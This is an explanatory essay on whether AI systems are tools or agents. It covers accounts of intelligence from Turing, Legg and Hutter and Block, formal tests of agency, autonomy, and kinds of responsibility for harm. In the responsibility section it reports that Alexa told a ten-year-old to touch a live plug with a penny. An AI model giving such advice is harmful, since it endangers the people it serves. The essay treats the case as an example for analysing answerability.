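# Tools, agents and intelligence: whether calling an AI system intelligent should depend on its autonomy and judgement, and who answers for harm

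## Three questions and the ideas needed to answer them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that perform tasks people do by thinking, such as holding a conversation, planning a route or spotting a pedestrian in the road. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about what kind of thing these systems are. Some call them tools, which serve the purposes of a user or maker and have none of their own. Others call at least some of them agents, which select actions in pursuit of goals, though definitions differ on how much more an agent needs. Companies also use "AI agents" as a product name for models that run in a loop with access to software, accounts or machines, so that they can take steps by themselves.

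Much of the argument depends on autonomy and judgement. Autonomy can mean working for a time without human direction. In moral philosophy it has the more demanding meaning of governing oneself by principles one could also reject. Judgement is deciding well where no rule settles the case. People who deny that AI systems are intelligent often think the systems lack one of these properties, and both also come up when people ask whom to blame for an accident.

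### One device, three questions

Consider a car system that warns its driver of hazards but does not steer or brake. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked people about such devices, including one that spoke to the driver and another that made the steering wheel vibrate. Suppose the device gives no warning and the car crashes. Is the device an agent? Is it intelligent? Who answers for the crash?

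Answering one of these questions does not settle the other two. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps its way round a room selects movements that lead to a clean floor, so it is an agent on an undemanding definition, but few people would call it intelligent. A program that finds proofs only when a mathematician types in a theorem seems intelligent but hardly seems like an agent. A bright six-year-old is both an agent and intelligent, yet when she floods the bathroom, the neighbours downstairs complain to her parents. A boiler is neither, and that fact does not determine whether the landlord, the fitter or the manufacturer should answer for a leak.

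People nonetheless combine these questions, often in one argument that an AI system is only a tool, so it is not intelligent, so its user is responsible. The step from lacking intelligence to the user being responsible fails even for simple tools. A hammer has no intelligence, but if its head flies off because the factory left out the wedge, the carpenter is not to blame. People also don't reliably reason this way. Longin and colleagues' participants called the AI warning device a tool and still gave it a share of the responsibility.

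The inference from "tool" to "not intelligent" has more support. Dumouchel (2019), in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, points out that people build tools to do what they cannot do themselves. A crane lifts more than any person, and a computer calculates faster. We should therefore expect a good tool to outperform people at some task, and an AI system that does so need not be anything more than a tool. Dumouchel adds that "intelligence", in people as in machines, refers to a loose cluster of abilities rather than a single faculty. Whether the inference is valid depends on which account of intelligence one accepts, and there are three main ones.

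### Intelligence as behaviour

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began by asking whether machines can think, but quickly replaced the question with a game. He thought it absurd to settle the question by looking at how people use the words "machine" and "think", because that would amount to taking an opinion poll. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them written questions and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version now known as the Turing test, the interrogator tries to tell a machine from a human being.

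Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Language models, which learn from large bodies of text to predict what comes next, have gone well past that mark. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people converse with a human and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then pick the human. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it 73 per cent of the time, so they were right only 27 per cent of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the exercise in Finnish, where the researchers had expected imitation to be harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. That is too few games to rule out a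 slight ability to tell the difference, but the judges clearly had no dependable method.

It is less clear what passing the test shows. Müller, in *Philosophy of AI*, reads Turing as offering a sufficient but not a necessary condition for intelligence, since people and animals that cannot type would fail. Even as a sufficient condition, the test depends heavily on the judge. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that there is no single Turing test, only many tests like it, and that an ordinary person having a friendly chat and an expert probing for weaknesses may reach opposite verdicts on the same system. One of Jones and Bergen's results supports this. They also tested ELIZA, a 1960s program that looks for key words such as "father" and returns a stock question about them, and interrogators took it for the human 23 per cent of the time.

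However, a behavioural account need not rest on one game. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that people credit one another with general intelligence based on conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and that machines should be judged the same way. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they sort the evidence into tiers that run from adequate conversation, through olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems, to revolutionary discoveries, and in early 2026 they placed the leading language models in the first two. Marcus replies in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmarks measure particular capabilities under controlled conditions, so success on them does not entail generality. This objection concerns how much behaviour Chen and colleagues have sampled,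 so someone could accept it and still hold that intelligence should be judged by behaviour.

If we judge intelligence by behaviour, a tool can be intelligent. A chatbot that waits for questions and answers them for its user's purposes can win Turing's game. The car device cannot play the game, but on Müller's reading this doesn't show whether the device is intelligent.

### Intelligence as success at goals

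A machine that plays Turing's game has to hide whatever it does better than people. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent pauses for about thirty seconds over a simple addition and then gives an answer that is wrong by 100. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) give this need for disguise as one reason to look for a different measure, because it makes the game a test of humanness. They wanted a measure that would apply to any system. They started from ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists, and found that these largely describe an individual pursuing some goal, with more or less success, in surroundings it does not fully know. Their own definition is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

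They express this mathematically as an exchange of signals. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent sends back an action. A policy, written π, is the rule that determines the next action from everything that has happened so far. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. "Always guess one" is a complete policy for this game, and it is the best policy if the coins are fair. Under a cleverer policy, the player would keep count of the results and change the guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

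The next task is to combine results from many environments into one number. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose rules a computer could simulate, with the restriction that the total reward available in any of them never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have equal weight. The weight of an environment μ depends on its complexity K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the weight. The score of a policy is then

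$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where E is the set of environments and V is the total reward that the policy can expect in environment μ.

A toy example of the sum has only two environments. The one with K = 1 has a weight of 0.5, and the one with K = 2 has a weight of 0.25.

| Policy | Expected reward where K = 1 | Expected reward where K = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
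| Specialist | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.525 |

The generalist scores higher although it never does anything perfectly. For the same reason, on a far larger scale, Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, a very low score. It plays superbly in one environment and is useless in the rest. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, because that program learns at least some regularity in almost every environment.

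The measure rewards sensible choices more than lucky ones. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, asks "Yes or No?" for each in turn, and hands over the note if the answer is yes. A sensible player soon says yes every time, not knowing that a yes in the thirteenth round will get them shot. A player who has missed the pattern and happens to say no in that round survives, but is still less intelligent than the one who said yes. Likewise, a crash is weak evidence that the silent car device's policy was bad.

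The weights are the most disputable part. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, even though a polynomial fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in decision making but rejects this appeal to simplicity. No program can compute K in general, and its value depends somewhat on the computer used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter expect the difference to be small for any reasonable choice of computer, but in the toy case one bit is enough to reverse the order. If the second environment took three bits to describe instead of two, the generalist would score 0.4125 and the specialist would win.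 Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition of intelligence and leave a practical test to later work.

The formula applies to tools because it applies to anything that maps inputs to outputs. Legg and Hutter define an "agent" as any function from the history so far to the next action, and they allow that it might be a program that prints the digits of a square root, or a person pressing buttons. The car device qualifies, since it takes in sensor readings and puts out a warning or silence. Its score would be tiny because it is too narrow to do anything useful away from traffic, not because it is a tool. The environment supplies the reward, and the agent need not have chosen or endorsed what earns it. A system with no purposes of its own, and so a tool in the full sense of the word, could therefore score close to the maximum.

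### Intelligence as the right inner process

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that good behaviour is not enough to make something intelligent. The machine holds conversations that last one hour, and people could type only finitely many strings of sentences in that time. A very large team of programmers lists every string in which one party's contributions are all sensible, and the machine stores the list. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might give the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins A, B, C and prints its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

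This machine replies sensibly to anything anyone could type. Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on the process that produces it. Block does not require that process to be human. In his view, Martians who reasoned by quite different mechanisms could be as intelligent as people, and it would be chauvinism to deny it. He claims only that at least one kind of process, looking up answers that someone else has thought of, does not count as intelligent.

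Block's machine can serve as a counterexample even though nobody could build it. He puts the number of strings at about 10 to the power of 1,500, more than the number of particles in the universe. But defining intelligence as a capacity for sensible replies makes a claim about the concept, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. One could amend the definition to require that the replies come without an explosive growth in search or storage, but that places a condition on what goes on inside the machine, which concedes Block's point. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes the example itself and contends that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence.

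Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table would be intelligent by their definition if it did well across a wide range of environments, regardless of how it worked. They differ from Block partly because they are defining something else. Legg and Hutter want a scale of capability for people who build machines, whereas Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason, which is not a matter of scoring higher than someone else. Block's is the more convincing account of what people ordinarily mean. Suppose Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly, and we then learn that Jones was copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. Everyone would stop giving Jones credit, even though the moves were just as good.

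The argument rules out the lookup table but leaves nearly every real system undecided. Block says that the table lacks a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps something to do with general principles of learning and problem-solving, and admits that he can't say much more. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site about Chen and colleagues' article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin goes further and treats language models as real examples of unintelligent systems with mostly good output. The lookup table can't establish that by itself, because one would also need evidence that language models work in a way that doesn't count as intelligent. Maudlin's stronger point is that knowing engineers built a system to produce humanlike text weakens the inference from its text to its intelligence, just as a shopper who knows that someone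 has been making imitation fruit can no longer trust a quick glance at the fruit bowl.

Of the three accounts, this one comes closest to the thought behind "only a tool". Block compares the lookup machine to a two-way radio because both convey somebody else's intelligence, as many tools do. A warning device that beeps whenever the car in front is less than forty metres away just applies a rule that an engineer chose. But Block explicitly rejects the general claim that a designed machine has only its designers' intelligence. If its makers equip a machine to learn and solve problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as people's intelligence is their own although they owe much of it to their parents. A warning device that had learned from recorded journeys to tell a child from a shadow would be a much harder case than the one that only measures distance, though both would equally be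 tools, since both exist to serve the driver.

So being a tool does not imply a lack of intelligence on any of these accounts. Anyone who argues that it does has to add a requirement for intelligence and show that tools cannot meet it.

### Four kinds of responsibility

The last part of the inference, "so its user is responsible", is ambiguous between at least four claims.

Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it helped bring that outcome about. If a postman slips on an icy doorstep, the ice is causally responsible for his fall, but it has done nothing wrong.

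A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it is appropriate to blame or praise them for it. A babysitter who leaves a toddler alone in the bath to chat on the phone is morally responsible if the child is harmed. Philosophers disagree about the exact conditions for moral responsibility, but these usually include some control over what happened and some awareness of what was at stake.

Answerability is a duty to explain an outcome to others, whether or not one is to blame for it. A teacher who brings a pupil home from a school trip with a broken wrist owes the parents an account of what happened, even if she took every reasonable care. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, writing on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, traces this sense to the word "responsible" itself, which describes someone from whom others may demand a response. A person with a good explanation may escape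 blame but still owe the explanation, and perhaps an apology.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or to bear a penalty, and it can exist without moral fault. If a bakery's driver scrapes a parked car while making deliveries, the bakery will usually have to pay for the damage, even though its owner did nothing wrong.

Kiener's example shows how one of these can apply without the others when an AI system is involved. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. Her mother heard and stepped in. If the girl had been hurt, Alexa's suggestion would have been among the causes. Amazon might have owed the family an explanation even if none of its staff could have foreseen the suggestion, and who should pay would have been a separate question. Kiener wants societies to settle in advance who must explain what to whom, when they should also face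 blame, and who pays.

In the case of the silent warning device, a driver who was reading a message at the wheel is to blame for that whether or not the device worked. If the driver was watching the road but could not see the hazard in the dark, there may be nobody to blame, and the manufacturer could still owe an explanation of why the sensors missed it. The driver's insurer or the manufacturer might have to pay, depending on local law. "The user is responsible" can thus be true in one sense and false in another for the same crash, and we can reach each of these verdicts without deciding whether the device is intelligent. The device can be causally responsible without being an agent of any kind, as the ice on the doorstep was. Whether it could also be to blame depends on what an agent is.

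## What separates a tool from an agent

The car warning device is an agent by the standards of computer science. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook on AI defines an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors, and the device has a camera to sense with and a vibrating steering wheel to act with. Philosophers usually require more. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, mentions accounts on which an agent needs intentions, free will or consciousness, which hardly anyone would say the device has. Most of the argument about AI falls between these extremes.

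### Three criteria and an octopus's tentacle

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, wanted a definition that would let software count as an agent without anyone having to show that it has mental states. They ask for three properties:

- Interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state, as a doorbell does.
- Autonomy: the system can change its state without a stimulus, as an alarm clock does at seven in the morning. This is much less than moral philosophers mean by the word.
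- Adaptability: the system can change the rules by which its state changes. An email filter does this if it starts to block a phrase after its owner has marked a few messages as junk.

Floridi and Sanders add that a system has these properties only at a "level of abstraction", the set of features someone has chosen to describe it by. In Figà-Talamanca's example, a self-driving car learns of an obstacle ahead and changes its route without telling the driver. A passenger who sees only the road may think the car has changed its rule from "take the ring road" to "take the bridge". An engineer who can read the program sees that it has followed one rule throughout, "take the fastest open road". The car is adaptable only at the passenger's level, so it can be an agent under one description but not another, as Floridi and Sanders accept. Figà-Talamanca takes their criteria to describe what a system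 is like inside, however anyone interprets it, but that is hard to reconcile with Floridi and Sanders's view that being an agent depends on the level of abstraction.

Figà-Talamanca's main objection is that an octopus's tentacle meets all three criteria. About three fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its tentacles. A tentacle reacts to touch and taste without involving the brain, and it keeps its reflexes for up to three hours after amputation. It also stores patterns of movement, which the animal probably acquires through experience. When the octopus fetches food, the tentacle itself determines where to bend, but fetching the food is still the octopus's action.

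When a living animal's tentacle brings food to its mouth, we can call the movement fetching. If a severed tentacle in a dish made exactly the same movement, with the same activity in its nerves, it would look like twitching. Figà-Talamanca says that the tentacle lacks "functional unity". On this view, AI systems are like the tentacle. The software in a self-driving car calculates a route and sends instructions to the wheels, but this counts as driving only because somebody wants to get somewhere.

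One might object that a sailor hauling on a rope also makes full sense only as part of a crew. Figà-Talamanca replies that we can see the sailor is acting on purpose even if we look at nobody else, whereas a compass needle just turns. This reply works well for compasses but is less convincing for recent software. If an AI agent's log shows that it compared train fares, found the cheapest ticket had sold out and tried the following day instead, you could tell what it was trying to do without knowing who had asked.

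The log would not show any purpose that began with the software, and Figà-Talamanca's argument depends on that absence. In its more careful form, functional unity requires a system to generate its own goals as well as pursue them. The tentacle and current AI systems both fail that condition. But it is a far stronger condition than having behaviour that makes sense by itself, and it has to be defended separately, because people spend much of their working lives pursuing goals that someone else chose.

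### Predicting a system from its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett set the question of inner purposes aside. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) he considered systems whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, a strategy he later called the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer uses it when they assume that the machine wants to win, has noticed the threat to its queen and will therefore move the queen. If such predictions work, the machine is an intentional system, "whatever its innards", as *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) puts it. Block's conversation machine would qualify, even though it only looks up its replies. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, stresses that this definition is permissive, since any object counts if we can usefully predict what it will do by assuming that it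 will behave rationally.

Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* applies Dennett's intentional stance to a thermostat, the standard difficult case for it. Suppose the thermostat closes its switch at midday and the heating comes on. We can say that it noticed the room was colder than 65 degrees, wanted the room to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would warm it. This description yields correct predictions, but so does the rule that the switch closes below 65, and the talk of wanting and thinking adds nothing to them.

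Bennett's answer is a stricter requirement, the "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many ways in response to many cues. It may dig, stalk, or sit by the kitchen door. A physiologist could describe the mechanism behind each movement, but the descriptions would probably not reveal any feature that the food-seeking movements share and the animal's other behaviour lacks. Once we say that the animal is after food, we can see what these movements have in common and predict what it will try next. The thermostat has only one response to one cue, so attributing a goal to it would not unify anything.

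Bennett's condition improves on Dennett's because it excludes the thermostat without requiring a hidden mental ingredient. Language models meet it fairly well. A model that a shop has set up to calm angry customers may apologise, ask for an order number or offer a refund, and these messages have little in common apart from their aim. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, classes language models as agent-like rather than tool-like on similar grounds, because they can use feedback to change how they approach a task. But the shop chose the model's aim, and neither Dennett's condition nor Bennett's depends on where a goal comes from.

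### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. The paper distinguishes two ways of describing a system: a device description, which gives the system's output for each input, and an agent description, which gives a goal and leaves the observer to work out which outputs would serve it. The calculation finds the probability that the system is an agent, given what it has done.

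Take a thermostat set to 20 degrees. An observer notes the temperature every few minutes and whether the heating comes on. One device description is "heat if the reading is below 20", and one agent description is "keep the room close to 20". The observer gives each description a starting weight, which in one version of the method halves with every extra bit of length, as in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. The observer then multiplies each weight by the probability that the description gave to what the thermostat actually did. Adding up the results for all the device descriptions gives a total D, and doing the same for the agent descriptions gives a total G. If the observer began with no preference between the two kinds, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

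$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{G}{D+G}$$

Suppose the thermostat has only these two descriptions, one mechanical and one as an agent. Both predict every output correctly, so only their length matters. If they are equally long, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 0.5. If the agent description is one bit longer, it gets half the weight of the mechanical one, and the probability falls to one third. Orseau and colleagues therefore treat the thermostat as a borderline case. They contrast it with the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network responds to a position without searching through future moves, so it is as reactive as a thermostat. But a mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

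Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that an experimenter steered around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The calculation compared two explanations of the triangle's movement, that it was a device reacting simply to the square ahead or an agent with the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, they were about 940 to one that it was an agent. On one run it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, and the odds in favour of an agent were still almost 100,000 to one, which Orseau and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of reaching that balloon. When the triangle moved at random, the probability that it was a device was 0.92.

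In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned away and went to the green one. The method classified it as an agent only if the calculation allowed for changes of goal; otherwise, the device description fitted better. The result therefore depends on which goals and changes of goal the observer thought to include. This weakness is easy to fix with four balloons, but nobody has a complete list of the goals a language model might have. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds.

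### Changing what an action does

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves just like something trying to stop the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this example to argue that we can't identify agents from their actual behaviour alone, as Orseau and colleagues try to do. They add that the comparison of descriptions doesn't work for a system with only a few possible behaviours, because those behaviours can hardly be described more briefly. A thermostat that only switches on and off seems to be such a system.

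"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock in a pipe doesn't meet this condition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse that can go left or right across an icy floor to look for cheese. The mouse reaches the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the chance of finding it is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if the mouse heads right and 0.3 if it heads left. If an experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, those chances swap, and the mouse starts heading left once it has had enough trials to learn of the change. The mouse is an agent because it changes its choice when the likely results of its choices change.

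We can run the same test on the thermostat, which switches on below 20 degrees, by replacing its heater with a cooler. The thermostat still switches on in a cold room, and now makes it colder. Its rule stayed the same even though switching on now has the opposite effect, so by itself it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built it to switch on above 20 degrees instead. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore passes the test, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their direction towards a goal from the process that made them.

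They treat programs trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. Such a program tries out actions, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Different rewards would have produced a different program, so the training process is an agent. The finished program usually isn't, because its policy is frozen. The two formal tests therefore seem to give different results for AlphaGo's network. "It wants to win" is by far the shortest description of its play, but if the rules changed so that capturing stones lost points, the frozen network would keep capturing them.

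Language models are harder to classify. Their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed while people use them. But if you tell an AI agent that the "archive" button in your company's software deletes files, it will normally stop pressing the button. One could call this a new policy, or the old policy responding to a new sentence. Kenton and colleagues let the mouse find out about the change, and they count people as agents because people adapt once informed, so it would be odd not to inform the software too. They also accept that their results depend on which variables the investigator puts into the model. For a language model, the result depends largely on whether one treats the instructions as part of the policy or as part of its input.

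### Acting alone or as part of a system

Dumouchel thinks most AI systems are agents only in name. He calls them "analytical agents", algorithms that we hold responsible for what a much larger system does. We say that the software in a cash machine decided to give us our money, although the mechanism that pushes out the notes was just as necessary. Without the machinery, the data and the network, the algorithm could do nothing. Its calculations may also be spread over many computers, so it makes no sense to ask where it is. By contrast, people and many other living things are embodied as individuals. Each is in one place at a time, and being there is enough for it to act there.

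A bank clerk can't approve a loan without the bank's computers and money either. Dumouchel's reasonable answer is that, although he needs complex systems to sell shares in London from his desk in Montreal, people also always act where they are. If the bank's network fails, the clerk can still get up and open a window, but the algorithm that scores loan applications can do nothing.

The self-driving car is a harder case because it has a body and moves about in one place at a time. Dumouchel still counts it as an analytical agent, because it has no needs of its own and only its designers and users care whether it arrives. His test is now whether the machine has interests, and no longer whether it depends on a larger system. This brings his position close to Figà-Talamanca's, since both require an agent's purposes to be its own. Dumouchel does not rule out artificial agents in the future, but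 he thinks people prefer not to build machines with interests because such machines might refuse to do what we ask.

### Agency as something people ascribe

All these accounts base agency on a fact about the system. Timaite and Castelle reject this in *Agents without Agency*. They argue that agency is a status people ascribe to one another as they interact, and that it can vary with the observer and the setting.

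Timaite and Castelle borrow two dimensions of agency from linguistic anthropology. Flexibility covers how far someone controls their behaviour, shapes it to achieve something and foresees how others will react. Accountability covers whether others praise or blame them, recognise their right to act, and expect them to meet obligations and give reasons. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six included controlling behaviour and shaping it to achieve something, but only one included any form of accountability.

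Timaite and Castelle suggest that people who use AI agents ask whether they would blame the software when it fails, or give it a present and expect one in return. If these questions sound absurd to you, you do not yet treat the software as an agent in their sense. Timaite and Castelle also point out that companies can benefit from calling a product an agent, because doing so can shift blame away from the firm that made it.

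This account explains why people argue heatedly over the label, but it doesn't easily cover things that act without having to answer to anyone. A fox that finds the henhouse door shut and digs under the fence is pursuing a goal, though nobody expects it to give reasons. If agency is only what others ascribe, it is also hard to say what slaveholders got wrong about the people they treated as property, who still made plans and carried them out. Timaite and Castelle could reply that the enslaved recognised one another as agents, but surely they would have been agents even if nobody had recognised them.

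It seems better to keep the definition of an agent flexible and to treat accountability as a separate question. Otherwise we would have to decide who answers for a harm before we could say whether an agent had caused it.

### Harari, Margaryan and the toaster

The historian Yuval Harari said on *The Daily Show* that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent" because, he said, it is the first technology that can make decisions and invent new ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, replies that it is a tool and that people should keep it one. Margaryan takes a humanist view of people, in which an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and thinks current machines can do none of these. Margaryan also rejects talk of "collaborating" with AI because collaborators need a similar status.

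Harari's reason supports only half of his claim. If AI systems make decisions, they are agents on the less demanding accounts, but they may still be tools. Margaryan's claim about forethought is also doubtful. In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton describe current AI agents as forming, simulating and evaluating plans, although they leave open how far this amounts to genuine reasoning. Self-reflection may be a safer criterion, but Margaryan does not explain why an agent needs it. The view that people ought to keep AI under control, whether or not it is right, does not show what AI is, since people also ought to keep bulls under control, which are not tools.

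In *An Agent or a Tool?*, Holtgrave defends the tool view more carefully. He concedes that "agent" can be defined to include AI, but asks what we gain by doing so when a person is also involved. A painter who buys a robot that paints to order is often surprised by the results at first. With practice, the painter learns what to ask for and what to expect, and comes to use the robot much like a brush. A bystander without this knowledge sees the robot moving and thinks it made the picture. In Holtgrave's view, we tend to call a machine an agent when we don't know how to use it. The machine's agency is a poor explanation for harm caused by misusing it, such as burning one's hair by trying to dry it with a toaster.

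Holtgrave argues that an AI system can be opaque, or give different answers to the same request, and still be mastered in this way. Holtgrave's examples are photographers, who get the pictures they want without knowing the physics of a camera, and someone who throws dice, who can intend a chance result without the dice being agents.

These are good replies, but the argument shows less than Holtgrave wants. An experienced shepherd knows what the dog will do at each whistle and can use it to drive a flock through a narrow gate. We may well say the shepherd penned the sheep, but the dog is still an agent, and a shepherd who thought of it as a long stick would handle it badly. Knowing how to use something can entitle the user to credit for the result, but it doesn't show that the thing isn't an agent.

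### Six cases

A fixed list of six cases makes the accounts easier to compare. The thermostat follows a single rule. The route planner is a phone app that finds the quickest way to an address and updates the route as traffic reports come in. The chat model answers messages and does nothing in between. The AI agent is the same model running in a loop with a web browser and a payment card, after someone has told it to book a trip. The last two are a guide dog and a human employee. Most of the verdicts below apply an account to a case that does not appear in the original work, so they are open to argument.

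| Condition for being an agent | Thermostat | Route planner | Chat model | AI agent | Guide dog | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive, autonomous and adaptable | No | Depends on the level of abstraction | Mostly no | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predictable from beliefs and goals | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A goal describes it better than a mechanism | About even | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes |
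| Would act differently if its actions had different effects | Only together with its designers | Only for changes in its traffic data | Depends on what counts as its policy | Depends on what counts as its policy | Yes | Yes |
| Generates the goals it pursues | No | No | No | Only the intermediate ones | Yes | Yes |
| Individually embodied, with its own interests | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
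| Others hold it to account | No | No | Varies with the user | Varies with the user | In part | Yes |
| Has forethought, intention and self-reflection | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | Doubtful | Yes |

The employee meets every condition and the thermostat meets none outright. Only the last two rows clearly pose a problem for the guide dog. Its trainer praises it but never asks it for reasons, and we don't know whether it reflects on itself. Few people would conclude that a dog is not an agent, so those two conditions seem to describe adult human agency more than agency in general.

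The accounts disagree most about the AI agent. It tends to meet conditions about how a system behaves but not those about whose purposes the system serves. More evidence about its behaviour may not settle the disagreement, because someone could watch it book a hundred trips without a mistake and still point out that it had no desire to travel.

Chai and Railton describe a system by its profile across seven capacities, each a matter of degree, rather than force a yes or no on whether it is an agent. The capacities are representing its surroundings, having goals, forming expectations about the value of possible actions, deciding between them, planning and monitoring itself, learning from the results, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has so little of these capacities that nobody thinks of it as much of an agent. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims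 towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on the reef. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room is on a similar level. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, provided that we remember how limited they are. A grain of sand in a current may follow a similar path to the larva, but nothing in the grain is organised to reach a destination.

The chat model and the AI agent are the same model with the same knowledge, but they have different profiles, which a single verdict would hide. The loop, the browser and the card let the agent carry a plan through many steps, see the results of its actions and continue without a person approving each step. Its profile is therefore higher on planning, learning from results and independence, although nobody has retrained the model. How much of an agent a model is depends partly on what people have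 connected it to.

### Whether something can be both

Harari and Margaryan disagree about whether AI is a tool or an agent, but they share the assumption that it can't be both. Whether they are right depends on what an agent needs. A tool in the full sense has no purposes of its own, but it can still select actions to pursue a goal set by somebody else. Chai and Railton observe that people currently usually specify the goal, and the AI system works out the intermediate goals and the plan. They also say that nothing in the general idea of agency requires goals to come from outside, so this arrangement could change.

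The AI agent that books the trip is therefore both a tool and an agent on any account based only on behaviour. On Figà-Talamanca's and Dumouchel's accounts, it is just a tool, because an agent must have purposes of its own. A tool in the full sense has none, so by their definitions nothing can be both.

Dogs and employees have purposes of their own, so they are not tools in the full sense. In everyday speech, though, a tool is anything that serves someone else's ends, and dogs and employees can do that and still be agents. A guide dog takes its owner to the post office for the owner's errand, but it also has wants of its own, such as dinner. Kenton and colleagues remark that people can be almost perfect agents in some settings and as easy to manipulate as tools in others. A courier who unknowingly delivers a parcel of drugs is the smuggler's tool, but has still chosen the route and found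 the house.

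## Autonomy as the test of intelligence

A courier who unknowingly delivers drugs serves someone else's purposes but still needs some intelligence to find the house. People often argue, however, that a machine that only serves someone else's purposes cannot be intelligent, because intelligence requires autonomy. To assess this argument, we need to know what autonomy means, and people who write about AI use the word in several ways.

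### Senses of autonomy

Engineers usually use "autonomy" to mean operational autonomy, the ability to work for some time without human direction. This is a matter of degree, since a washing machine can work undirected for an hour and a night watchman for a whole shift.

Dumouchel points out that this kind of autonomy is always relative to an environment. A tiger finds its own food in the jungle but depends on its keepers when it is confined to a zoo. A robotic lawnmower works by itself only where it has electricity, a charging station and ground it can drive over, so it loses its autonomy if we widen its surroundings.

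Dumouchel explains the difference by what counts as adapting. For a tiger, adapting means surviving and reproducing, while for a lawnmower it means whatever the maker has decided, such as cutting the grass and going back to recharge. The maker also chooses what the machine can detect and leaves out anything the task doesn't seem to need, so a mower whose maker didn't think of hedgehogs will treat one as grass.

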